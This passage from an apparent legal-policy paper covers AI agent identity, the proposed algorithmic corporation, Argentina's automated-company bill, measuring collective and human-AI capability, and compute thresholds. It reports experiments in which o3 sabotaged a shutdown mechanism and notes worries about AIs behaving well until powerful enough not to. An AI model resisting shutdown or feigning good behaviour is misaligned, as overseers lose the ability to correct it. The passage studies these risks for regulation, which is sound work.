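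The comparison between corporations and AI systems is limited, because a corporation's decisions pass through people, whom a court can question and punish, while an AI system's decisions may not. A firm with human staff and AI agents makes both kinds of decisions. For most purposes the company can be held responsible for both, because it is already a legal person with its own money.

### Is a large company already a superintelligence?

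If a company can be an agent, it may also be a very capable one. The novelist Charles Stross called corporations slow AIs in a 2017 talk, and others have argued that large companies are already superintelligences. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The claim that a large company fits this definition assumes that intelligence depends on what a system achieves and not on what it is made of, that a company is a single system, that it greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains, and that the definition compares it with individual people.

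A law can reasonably judge intelligence by results, because the danger of a cyberattack does not depend on who or what planned it. Work by Hutchins, and by List and Pettit, makes it plausible that a well-run company is a single system, though many companies are only partly coherent.

The argument fails on its claim about performance, at least for companies made up of people. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to that claim in his essay *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Companies do far better than individuals on work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing, for example, designs a better airliner than any one of its engineers could. On work that does not divide well, a company is about as good as its best employee. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have hired a strong Go player, but it would probably have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky also mentions the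 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. This example is weaker than the Go one, since voting may be a bad way to organise a chess team.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in *Things That Are Not Superintelligences* (2015) that adding members gives a group more labour and variety, but some tasks require a better mind. A team of chimpanzees, however large, could not learn to write, and a team of ordinary eight-year-olds could not beat a chess grandmaster.

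Both replies depend on the assumption that the members are human, but a company can now beat any Go champion by running a free program. Yudkowsky's observation still holds if we generalise it to say that, on a task that cannot be divided, an organisation is about as good as its best part, which may be a machine. So the replies show that Boeing was not a superintelligence in 2015, but not that a firm of people and AI agents could never become one.

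Comparing companies with individuals is also a choice. A large company looks superhuman at a great many things when compared with one person, but it usually looks ordinary when compared with other companies. Bostrom describes a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Current systems include existing firms and scientific communities, so today's companies cannot qualify. Bostrom's own example is a planet with our technology and a million times our population.

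### Whose ability a definition counts

A careless legal definition could therefore cover companies that use no AI at all. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Suppose a legislature adapted this to cover any such "system" that outperforms any individual human. A large engineering company designs bridges, writes software and manages budgets better than any one person could do all three. It is also autonomous, in the sense that nobody outside it directs its daily work. The company would meet the definition unless "system" excluded people.

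A court would probably reject that result, since the law would be about AI. A mixed organisation such as A and B is a harder case. If their 40 people and several thousand agents do something no individual could, the companies can attribute this to the people and a regulator can attribute it to the agents. The law has to specify whose ability counts and what to compare it with.

| Whose ability counts | Compared with | What a test at A and B would show |
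|---|---|---|
| The model, with stated tools and a stated computing budget but no human help | One skilled person | What company D's model can do by itself |
| People who use the model | The same people without it | How much the model helps the staff |
| The whole organisation, both staff and agents | A similar organisation without AI agents | What the 40 people and their agents achieve together |

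The right choice depends on who has the duty. Company D can test its own model, with or without a user, but it cannot know how each customer will organise thousands of copies. Only A and B can describe their whole operation. A law meant to cover both the model and its use in a large automated firm would need two definitions. Both should specify a computing budget, since extra copies and time can improve the same model's results. A separate problem is whether anyone can measure a whole organisation's ability as a single quantity.

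### Which AI did it?

So far the agents have counted as parts of a firm. But they may also be actors in their own right, and then the law has to tell them apart. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the user's home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

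Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need to establish. Thin identity connects each action of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Making this connection is difficult because one agent can pretend to be another, and starting a new copy is far easier than stealing a person's identity. Thick identity divides the AIs themselves into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. It resembles List and Pettit's test, applied to a swarm of programs instead of a board.

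They think thin identity is not enough because owners cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do. If a shop employee commits a murder that no manager could have prevented, holding only the employer liable would do little to prevent the next one, so the law also deters the employee. They think the law could deter an AI agent in a similar way, by making its goals harder to reach when it causes harm.

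A penalty deters only if it reaches the right agent. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins only care that one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to everything, and the law has to punish both. The law therefore has to draw the boundaries between agents according to the structure of the twins' goals.

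Arbel and colleagues list six reasons why AIs resist this kind of counting:

- One agent can split into a swarm.
- Models from different companies can work together on one task.
- A long-running agent may receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original remains.
- Some agents exist only for the length of a short task.
- A copy may include the weights alone or the whole conversation so far, and two copies can then develop in different directions.
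- Nobody can read a model's goals from its weights, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

There is a little evidence on how models treat their own copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When told that the computer held their only copy, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. The result is suggestive, but a change of wording may alter a model's behaviour for many reasons.

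### The algorithmic corporation

Their solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. A public registry would record its owners. When an A-corp was set up, an AI manager would receive a secret digital key. Whatever the manager did with the key would legally be an act of the A-corp, and nothing else would be. The manager could also issue narrower permissions, such as letting one copy inspect network settings but not change them, or letting another spend up to $100. A bank would check the permission without having to know how many AIs were behind it.

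This provides thin identity fairly directly, because investigators can trace an action from the permission to the A-corp and then to its owner. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI agent needs money, legal permissions and above all computing power to achieve almost any goal. If these belong to the A-corp, the AI with the key puts them at risk whenever it shares control, so it has a reason to give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals. An AI told to book a flight to Istanbul should not hand the key to a copy told to book one to Copenhagen, but it could safely let that copy compare taxi prices.

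Some managers will misjudge this, and the AIs inside their A-corps will spend the assets on conflicting projects until the A-corps can no longer pay for computing power. Over time, the surviving A-corps should mostly be those with coherent goals. The government would never have to decide how many agents an A-corp contains. Fines and damages would fall on the A-corp, and whichever AIs controlled it would have a reason to avoid them.

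The resource argument has gaps. Coherent goals can still be harmful, and an A-corp may injure many people before it runs out of money. The leverage also works only if the agents have no other source of computing power. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that act in public to present an A-corp's credentials, and businesses to check them. That would make it hard for an unregistered agent to rent chips, but it would do less to stop someone from running a downloaded model on chips they already own.

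A human owner who disliked the AIs' goals could withdraw the A-corp's assets and close it. Arbel and colleagues concede this, but suggest that owners of successful A-corps might let the AIs spend part of the money as a kind of salary.

Arbel and colleagues also favour limited liability, so an owner would normally lose no more than the value of the A-corp. They point to veil piercing as the remedy when owners put too little money into a risky A-corp. Courts have been reluctant to use it, however. In *Walkovszky*, the court declined to hold the owner of the ten taxi companies personally liable. Arbel and colleagues are open to stricter rules if limited liability works badly. Requiring a minimum amount of capital or insurance would be simpler than relying on judges to make exceptions.

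Hadfield and Koh compare personhood for AI agents with registering each agent to a human who answers for everything it does. They see a difficulty with registration because the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor avoid, and ordinary agency law limits an employer's liability to acts within the agent's authority. It is hard to say what lies outside the authority of an AI agent whose only instruction was to make a million dollars. Personhood avoids that problem only if the agent has assets that a court can seize.

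### Objections to the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues argue that threats and rewards can work on AI agents because an agent that pursues goals will tend to avoid whatever makes those goals harder to reach. This claim is only about behaviour, so it answers the philosophical objection that software lacks the fears and desires that make threats and rewards work on people. They have also built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties. But the simulation spells out the penalties, so it cannot settle the practical question of whether an agent in the middle of a long task will give proper weight to a lawsuit that may come a year later.

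A more serious worry is that an AI might behave well only until it has enough power to misbehave, and that an A-corp would help it gather that power. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp at least keeps them where courts can see and confiscate them. They add that an A-corp gives the AI a legal way to pursue its goals, and that other A-corps would have an interest in defending the system they profit from. These replies are reasonable for frauds and accidents but weak for a single catastrophe, because confiscation would come too late.

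A-corps might also come to own much of the economy and leave people with little influence. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits from automation will go to someone in any case, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical sectors. These remedies assume that rich A-corps would not gain much influence over the governments that tax them, but some ordinary corporations have gained such influence.

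The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mainly to criminals. Arbel and colleagues think agents will do business whether or not the law recognises them, so registration would make crime harder. This is probably true for agents that want to deal with banks and large companies, but criminals who deal with one another would have little reason to register.

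For AI thresholds, A-corps would add companies but not necessarily actors. In California, A-corps controlled by a developer would be its affiliates, so their revenue would count with the developer's. But the developer would also have one more way to split up a large training run. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registration and capital to discourage people from creating large numbers of A-corps. Those costs might deter someone with a home assistant, but they would hardly matter to a laboratory that spends $600 million a year on research.

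### Argentina's automated companies

President Javier Milei's government proposed something similar in a reform of company law that it sent to Argentina's Senate at the end of May 2026. elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* quotes the reform's definition of an automated company, or *sociedad automatizada*, as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. The company would be liable with its own assets for any damage these systems cause. As an example, an official described an algorithm that writes news articles, which a newspaper could hire as a company. According to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*, the company would have to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name.

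Argentina's government hopes to attract investment. In La Nación's *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina*, the responsible ministry says that an AI agent can take real risks only within a structure that has its own assets and limited liability. The ministry's model is Ireland, which drew foreign companies with favourable laws and taxes. The minister, Federico Sturzenegger, imagines 50 million AI agents producing for the world and paying taxes in Argentina.

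In June, Milei presented the plan in the Financial Times as a law for "non-human corporations". The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Reports differ on how much the bill would have left to AI. In July, CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* cited corporate lawyers who said an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who found that the original text allowed boards of AI agents.

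Arbel and colleagues welcome the idea but not the details. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they call the naming rule "A label, not a leash". The bill makes the company pay for harm that its agents cause, but it doesn't provide for digital keys or a register of the agents' credentials, so a victim might be unable to find out which company's agents were responsible. This is again the problem of thin identity, which a liability rule does not solve.

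The bill has not become law. On 11 August, Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that the governing party had revived the debate in committee. Later that month, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government had decided to amend the bill after criticism, mainly its provisions on automated companies. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, said that the new version would require each company to have humans responsible for it. The bill was still before the Senate when iProfesional described these changes, and its text could change again.

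A human administrator would give victims someone to sue or question, but would not affect a revenue threshold like California's, which counts an affiliate's sales whether people or agents run the affiliate.

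## Whether a firm's ability can be measured as one quantity

A company can be one legal person, or one agent in List and Pettit's sense, without having one level of ability. A and B might be excellent at writing software and poor at designing experiments. A capability threshold for the whole firm would work best if a single score predicted how well the firm does most kinds of work. Psychologists have looked for such a score in small groups and disagree about whether they have found one. AI makes the problem harder because combining people with AI agents, or AI agents with each other, sometimes produces worse results.

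### One score for a group

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number called general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups have a similar general ability, which they called collective intelligence, or c. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five across two studies.

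In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and did a typing exercise. Each member also took an intelligence test. At the end, every group played checkers against a computer as the criterion task, a separate test whose result a good measure of general ability should predict.

Woolley and colleagues then checked whether a group's scores on the five tasks rose and fell together. The usual measure is the correlation, r, which is 1 when two scores move in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Five tasks form ten pairs, and the average correlation across those pairs was 0.28. A technique called factor analysis looks for the weighted combination of scores, or factor, that captures as much as possible of the variation between groups. If all pairs of p tasks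 had the same correlation r, the first factor would capture this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

If every pair of the five tasks had a correlation of 0.28, the first factor would capture 2.12 divided by 5, or about 42 percent, of the variance. The actual correlations were unequal, and the first factor captured just over 43 percent. This is less impressive than it looks, because each factor would capture 20 percent if the tasks were completely unrelated. But the second factor captured only 18 percent, and 43 percent is within the 30 to 50 percent that the first factor usually captures in individual intelligence tests.

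A group's c score is its score on that first factor. The score had a correlation of 0.52 with success at checkers, so it accounted for about 27 percent (0.52 squared) of the variation in success. The members' average intelligence and the best member's intelligence had only weak correlations with success, which were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain them.

In the second study, which had 152 groups and more varied tasks, the first factor explained 44 percent of the variance and the second explained 20 percent. The criterion task was an architectural design problem. Intelligence predicted the results of 63 people who worked on the problem alone (r = 0.33). When groups worked on it, c was a significant predictor of their results, but the members' average intelligence was not.

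Across both studies, c correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and the smartest member's intelligence (0.19). It correlated somewhat more strongly with social sensitivity (0.26), measured by how well members read emotions from pictures of people's eyes. Among the groups that wore recording badges, those in which a few people did most of the talking had lower scores (r = −0.41 between c and the unevenness of speaking turns). Groups with more women had higher scores, largely because the women did better on the eye test. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* cites research in which many people scored near the maximum on that test, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

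### The dispute over the general factor

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that the evidence for c was weak. They found that this general factor explained little of the variation in many tasks. In the first study by Woolley and colleagues, for example, c had a correlation of 0.86 with the visual puzzles but only 0.38 with brainstorming, so it accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the puzzles and 14 percent in brainstorming. A regulator who knew only a group's c score would know little about how well the group brainstorms.

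Credé and Howardson also suspected that some of the correlation between task scores was an artefact. If a few groups make no effort on any task, they score low on all of them, and the tasks appear related even if they draw on different abilities. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation and that Credé and Howardson had misread the evidence on individual tasks. They agreed that the measures needed improvement.

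The psychologists Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta raised a different objection in 2017, after three studies with 312 people. *High-performing teams* quotes their finding that the members' average intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences in group scores. If that is right, c mostly measures individual intelligence, and testing a group would add little to testing its members. *High-performing teams* also reports its own test with 85 university students, in which two factors fitted the results better than one.

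*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined the results of earlier studies and found that c had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on criterion tasks across 857 groups. In the studies that also measured individual intelligence, covering 366 groups, members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.06 with performance. Older analyses of a much wider literature had put that correlation at 0.28, however, so c may not be the better predictor. Rowe and colleagues also found that about 80 percent of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce c had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed at least in part.

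The largest analysis from the first camp is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, c, that predicts performance on other tasks. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), how a group worked together was about twice as important for predicting c as the skill of its members. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed a dataset of the same size and favoured a more complicated model, with three factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning.

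The pooled analysis makes it likely that small groups which do well on one short task tend to do well on others. It does not settle whether c is distinct from the members' own intelligence, since Woolley is one of its authors and the independent replications went badly. The evidence also comes from groups of typically two to six people working on tasks that last minutes or hours, so it gives only weak support for conclusions about a company that works for years and consists mostly of software.

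Even an undisputed c factor would make an awkward legal threshold because it is a relative score. In the first study, the average group had a c of zero by construction, and scores ranged from −2.67 to 1.56. If every group became twice as good at everything, the recalculated average would still be zero. A legislature would have to fix the tasks and a reference population in advance, and decide what to do when the tasks became too easy.

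### Augmentation and synergy

A team of people and AI can succeed by two standards. It achieves augmentation if it scores higher than the people alone, and synergy if it scores higher than either the people or the AI alone.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Staff alone | 60 |
| Agents alone | 80 |
| Staff and agents together | 72 |

The combination beats the staff by 12, so there is augmentation, but it does worse than the agents alone by 8, so there is no synergy. This could happen if the staff make the final decisions and overrule the agents 20 times, correcting 6 wrong decisions and spoiling 14 right ones. If they corrected 10 and spoiled only 4, the total would be 86 and there would be synergy. The same staff and agents can therefore score above or below the agents alone, depending on how well the staff judge when to intervene.

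In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mainly from tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. Combining the two tended to help where people were already better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better.

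The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence of how well today's combinations perform. The pattern may matter more than the averages, because if it still holds, human involvement will lower the score on more and more tasks as models improve.

### People with AI at work

Newer experiments use tasks closer to real work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing solutions to real problems from their own business units. The best proposals went to managers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side.

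People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Researchers and commercial staff who used AI both proposed a balance of technical and commercial ideas, whereas those without it leaned towards their own specialty. The gains came mostly from better initial ideas rather than better choices among them, and human judgement remained valuable for making those choices.

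This is good evidence of augmentation in a real company, and it suggests that headcount is a poor measure of what a company can do. It cannot show synergy, because all four conditions included at least one person and nobody measured what the AI would have proposed alone.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has studied how much AI speeds up software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes the method. Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random for which of them they could use AI. In a later update, METR (2026) gives the result as 19 percent more time with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. (A confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.)

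METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4 percent less time (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the keenest users were missing. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. The drop in pay from $150 an hour in the first trial probably made these problems worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to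 say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

These problems would also affect any legal test that compares an organisation with a similar one that has no AI agents. As agents become ordinary tools, fewer firms and workers will be able or willing to serve as the comparison, and those that do will be increasingly unusual.

A firm's measured gain from AI also depends on whether it measures speed or value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked how much more value they created with AI, which it distinguished from how long the same tasks would have taken without it. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week. That is a huge gain in speed, but the gain in value may be small if the researcher would never have bothered to build the display by hand. A firm could therefore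 honestly report two very different figures for the same improvement.

### Novices and hazardous tasks

Developers and governments worry most about whether AI helps people with little training do dangerous things. Researchers call this help "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance that results from access to AI. Uplift, like augmentation, is therefore a comparison between people with AI and people without it.

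Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

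The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. This is augmentation without synergy, as in the example of the 100 pieces of code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give.

A laboratory study gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with only the internet. Over eight weeks, they worked without guidance on practical laboratory tasks related to virology. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain.

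The results showed signs of a smaller benefit. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and usually got further before giving up. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The two trials are compatible, because a novice can copy an answer from a screen, but handling equipment takes practice that a written explanation cannot fully replace. Both trials used models from 2025, which later models have far surpassed. The laboratory trial is still useful as a warning against inferring what people can do with a model from how well the model does on written tests. Its participants had access to leading models of the generation that included OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94 percent of expert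 virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting.

In other trials, the result depended heavily on the model and the design. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial of Anthropic's Claude 3 that found no significant uplift, and a later one in which scores rose by a factor of 1.70 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 with Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. So a developer has already used the joint performance of people and AI to help decide which safety rules apply, though under its own policy rather than a law.

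Small trials can also give false reassurance. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial with 20 participants that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, an existing one. The difference was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The data can hardly support so firm a conclusion, because a trial of this size can miss a large difference. Suppose that ten people used each model, and that five succeeded with one and two with the other. Even if the models were equally helpful, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in six.

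*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that such results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get, and that decision-makers often do not know when a result stops applying. A trial with students would reveal little about what the experienced researchers at A and B could do with the same model.

### When more agents help

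A and B can also put more agents on a task without adding people. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, planning in a game and software engineering. Every configuration had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so differences in performance came from the models and how the agents were organised.

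The best result was on financial analysis, where a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than one agent. The worst was on planning, where a team of agents working independently scored 70 percent lower than one agent. If a single agent scored 40 out of 100 on each task, the first team would score about 72 and the second about 12.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can study revenue while another studies costs. In planning, each step depends on the one before, so an agent needs to know everything that has happened so far. A single agent has all of it in one record, while a team has to pass it along in short messages, which lose detail and use up part of the budget. On the planning task, all four kinds of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

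Teams also spread mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked independently and 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work. Extra agents tended to lower the score on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. As models improve, single agents will pass that mark on more tasks, and teams may help less often.

Later results are broadly similar. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) added copies of the same model to a team and found that accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, more sharply on reasoning than on knowledge questions. With small models, accuracy only fell. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaced a team with one agent that could choose from a library of skills. The single agent performed nearly as well with much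 less computation, until the library held too many easily confused skills.

A firm could easily satisfy a law that counted agents by merging fifty specialised agents into one agent with fifty skills, while keeping much the same ability.

These studies leave open how much a firm gains from running thousands of copies. Kim and colleagues held the computing budget fixed, so every extra agent left less for the others. A firm with enough money can give each copy a full budget. It can also assign the copies unrelated tasks that need no coordination. A thousand agents that each fix a different fault may do nearly a thousand times as much work as one, even if they would do badly working together on a single plan. The number of agents is therefore a better measure of how much work a firm can do than of how hard a problem it can solve.

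### Why ability does not add up

Revenue and training compute are sums, so a regulator can add firm A's figures to firm B's even if their staff never meet. Ability can't be added this way because it depends on how the parts work together. At Procter & Gamble, one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, a person and a model together often did worse than the model alone. Giving each employee, agent and unit of computation a fixed score and adding up the scores could not reproduce both results.

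A more elaborate formula would not help much. Kim and colleagues built a statistical model from the features of the task, the team and the underlying AI. Their model identified the best form of organisation for 87 percent of the configurations held back for testing, but explained only about 37 percent of the variation in scores. A regulator cannot calculate a whole firm's ability from a list of its staff and computers if researchers cannot closely predict how a few agents will score on a standard test.

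A rule for aggregating ability would therefore have to require testing A and B together on a task instead of adding up their separate abilities. The ownership tests that decide whose revenue counts do not show what companies can do together. Two companies with the same owner may be unable to combine their work, and independent companies may do so easily if they have a good contract.

A test of the model alone overstates what the firm can do when the work needs manual skills, equipment or knowledge that the staff lack, as in the laboratory trial. It understates what the firm can do when the staff supply something the model lacks, or give it better tools, more time and a way to check its answers.

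For work that agents can do entirely on a computer, though, the agents' score alone sets a minimum for what the firm could do, because the firm can let them work alone if they do better without the staff. In the example, A and B usually score 72 when reviewing code, but they could reach 80 tomorrow by telling their staff not to interfere. A law concerned with what a firm could do should look at the best arrangement reasonably open to it. For the same reason, the lack of synergy in many experiments is no evidence that a firm with AI is safe.

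### What a regulator could measure

The most direct approach is to test the firm on a short list of specific tasks and keep the scores separate. For a law about catastrophic risk, the tasks would represent the dangers the legislature has in mind, such as attacks on computer networks, and could be harmless substitutes for them. A firm that is excellent at one dangerous task and poor at nine harmless ones would look mediocre on an average of all ten.

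Testers should run each task under three conditions: staff alone, agents alone, and both together. Many experiments leave one out. Without the agents-only condition, a tester cannot tell whether the staff improve the result or hold it back. The staff-only condition shows how much the AI adds, but it will become harder to arrange as people lose the habit of working without AI. A regulator could avoid that problem by using a fixed standard, which needs no comparison group. For example, it could test whether the firm can complete a given task within two days and a stated computing budget.

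METR lists several other ways to track AI's effect on software work, including records of how developers use it, questionnaires, and tests of what agents can finish alone. Usage records are probably the most useful for a regulator, because a firm produces them anyway. The records could show how many agents ran at once, how much computation they used, and what share of their tasks they finished without human help. None of these figures measures ability, but a sudden rise in any of them would be a good reason to test the firm again.

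Such tests probably should not decide which firms a law covers. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks and 153 people to test one set of tasks, and published the results half a year later, when newer models were available. As with tests of a model, a firm could not know its duties until the testing was over, and it would have a reason to do badly. It could easily do so, because dividing the work poorly can ruin the result. A trigger based on compute or spending avoids these problems, and the law could then require the firms it covers to test their whole organisation.

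They would still have some reason to underperform, since a high score might bring stricter safeguards. An outside tester could reduce this risk by choosing the tasks and trying several arrangements instead of accepting the one the firm proposes. At A and B, the tester might run the same security task with the agents alone, with a coordinator checking their work, and with the companies' best engineers in charge, and record the highest score.

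## AI that does the research staff's work

AI research is a special case among the tasks that A and B could give their agents, because compute rules mostly assume that people do the research and machines do the training. The computation behind an experiment usually doesn't count toward a model's total when a researcher uses the findings to design a better model, but it may count when an agent does the same. Leading developers have also begun to measure how much agents speed up their research, and parts of their safety policies now depend on the result.

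### Lessons learnt by humans

The European Commission's total for systemic risk includes most compute that improves a model, but a provider may exclude compute that does so "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards.

This exception makes sense for human research. A researcher's knowledge comes from years of experiments, some of them at other companies, and it helps with every later model. No developer could work out how much of the computation used in those experiments should count toward the next model.

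Suppose a provider spends 0.5×10^25 FLOP on exploratory experiments and then trains a model with 0.7×10^25. If its researchers studied the results and wrote the training recipe (the choice of data, settings and steps), only the 0.7×10^25 counts, and the model is below the threshold of 10^25. If AI agents analysed the results and wrote the recipe, and nobody looked at the results before training began, the experiments may count too. That would bring the total to 1.2×10^25, and the provider would have to notify the Commission.

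The wording favours counting the experiments. The exception refers to humans, and an agent is not one. The word "only" also suggests that the Commission meant the exception to be narrow. The practical reason for the exception is weaker here too, because agents leave logs that can show which experiments led to which choices. The Commission already counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, where a machine's output also goes into training without a person interpreting it first.

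On the other hand, the experiments have the same effect on the model whether a researcher or an AI agent interprets them. In neither case do they change its parameters or supply its training data. The Commission describes its exclusions as examples and expects the list to change with the technology, so it could treat an agent's lessons like a researcher's. If it did not, two providers could run identical experiments and train identical models, but only the one that relied on agents would have a model above the threshold. That provider could probably have stayed below it by paying an employee to read the agents' summary and approve the training recipe.

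Counting the experiments is the better reading of the current text, but it needs a rule for mixed work. The table shows the total if the provider counted only the experiments where the agents drew the lessons.

| Share of experimental compute interpreted by agents | Experiments counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7×10^25 FLOP |
| Half | 0.25×10^25 | 0.95×10^25 FLOP |
| Four fifths | 0.4×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 FLOP |
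| All | 0.5×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 FLOP |

The model passes the threshold once the agents' share exceeds three fifths, and the provider may not know that share. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports how OpenAI's researchers divided credit for two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers attributed every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. A strict reading of the exception would not cover the experiments behind either idea, because the lessons were not learnt only by humans.

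The total could be much larger than in the example. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs made up about 12 percent of the Chinese developer MiniMax's spending on research computing. If the same proportion held for the provider's compute, and if agents interpreted all the work outside the final run and that work all served one model, a final run of 0.7×10^25 FLOP would mean a total of almost 6×10^25 FLOP. The agents' own computation might also count, because it contributed to the model.

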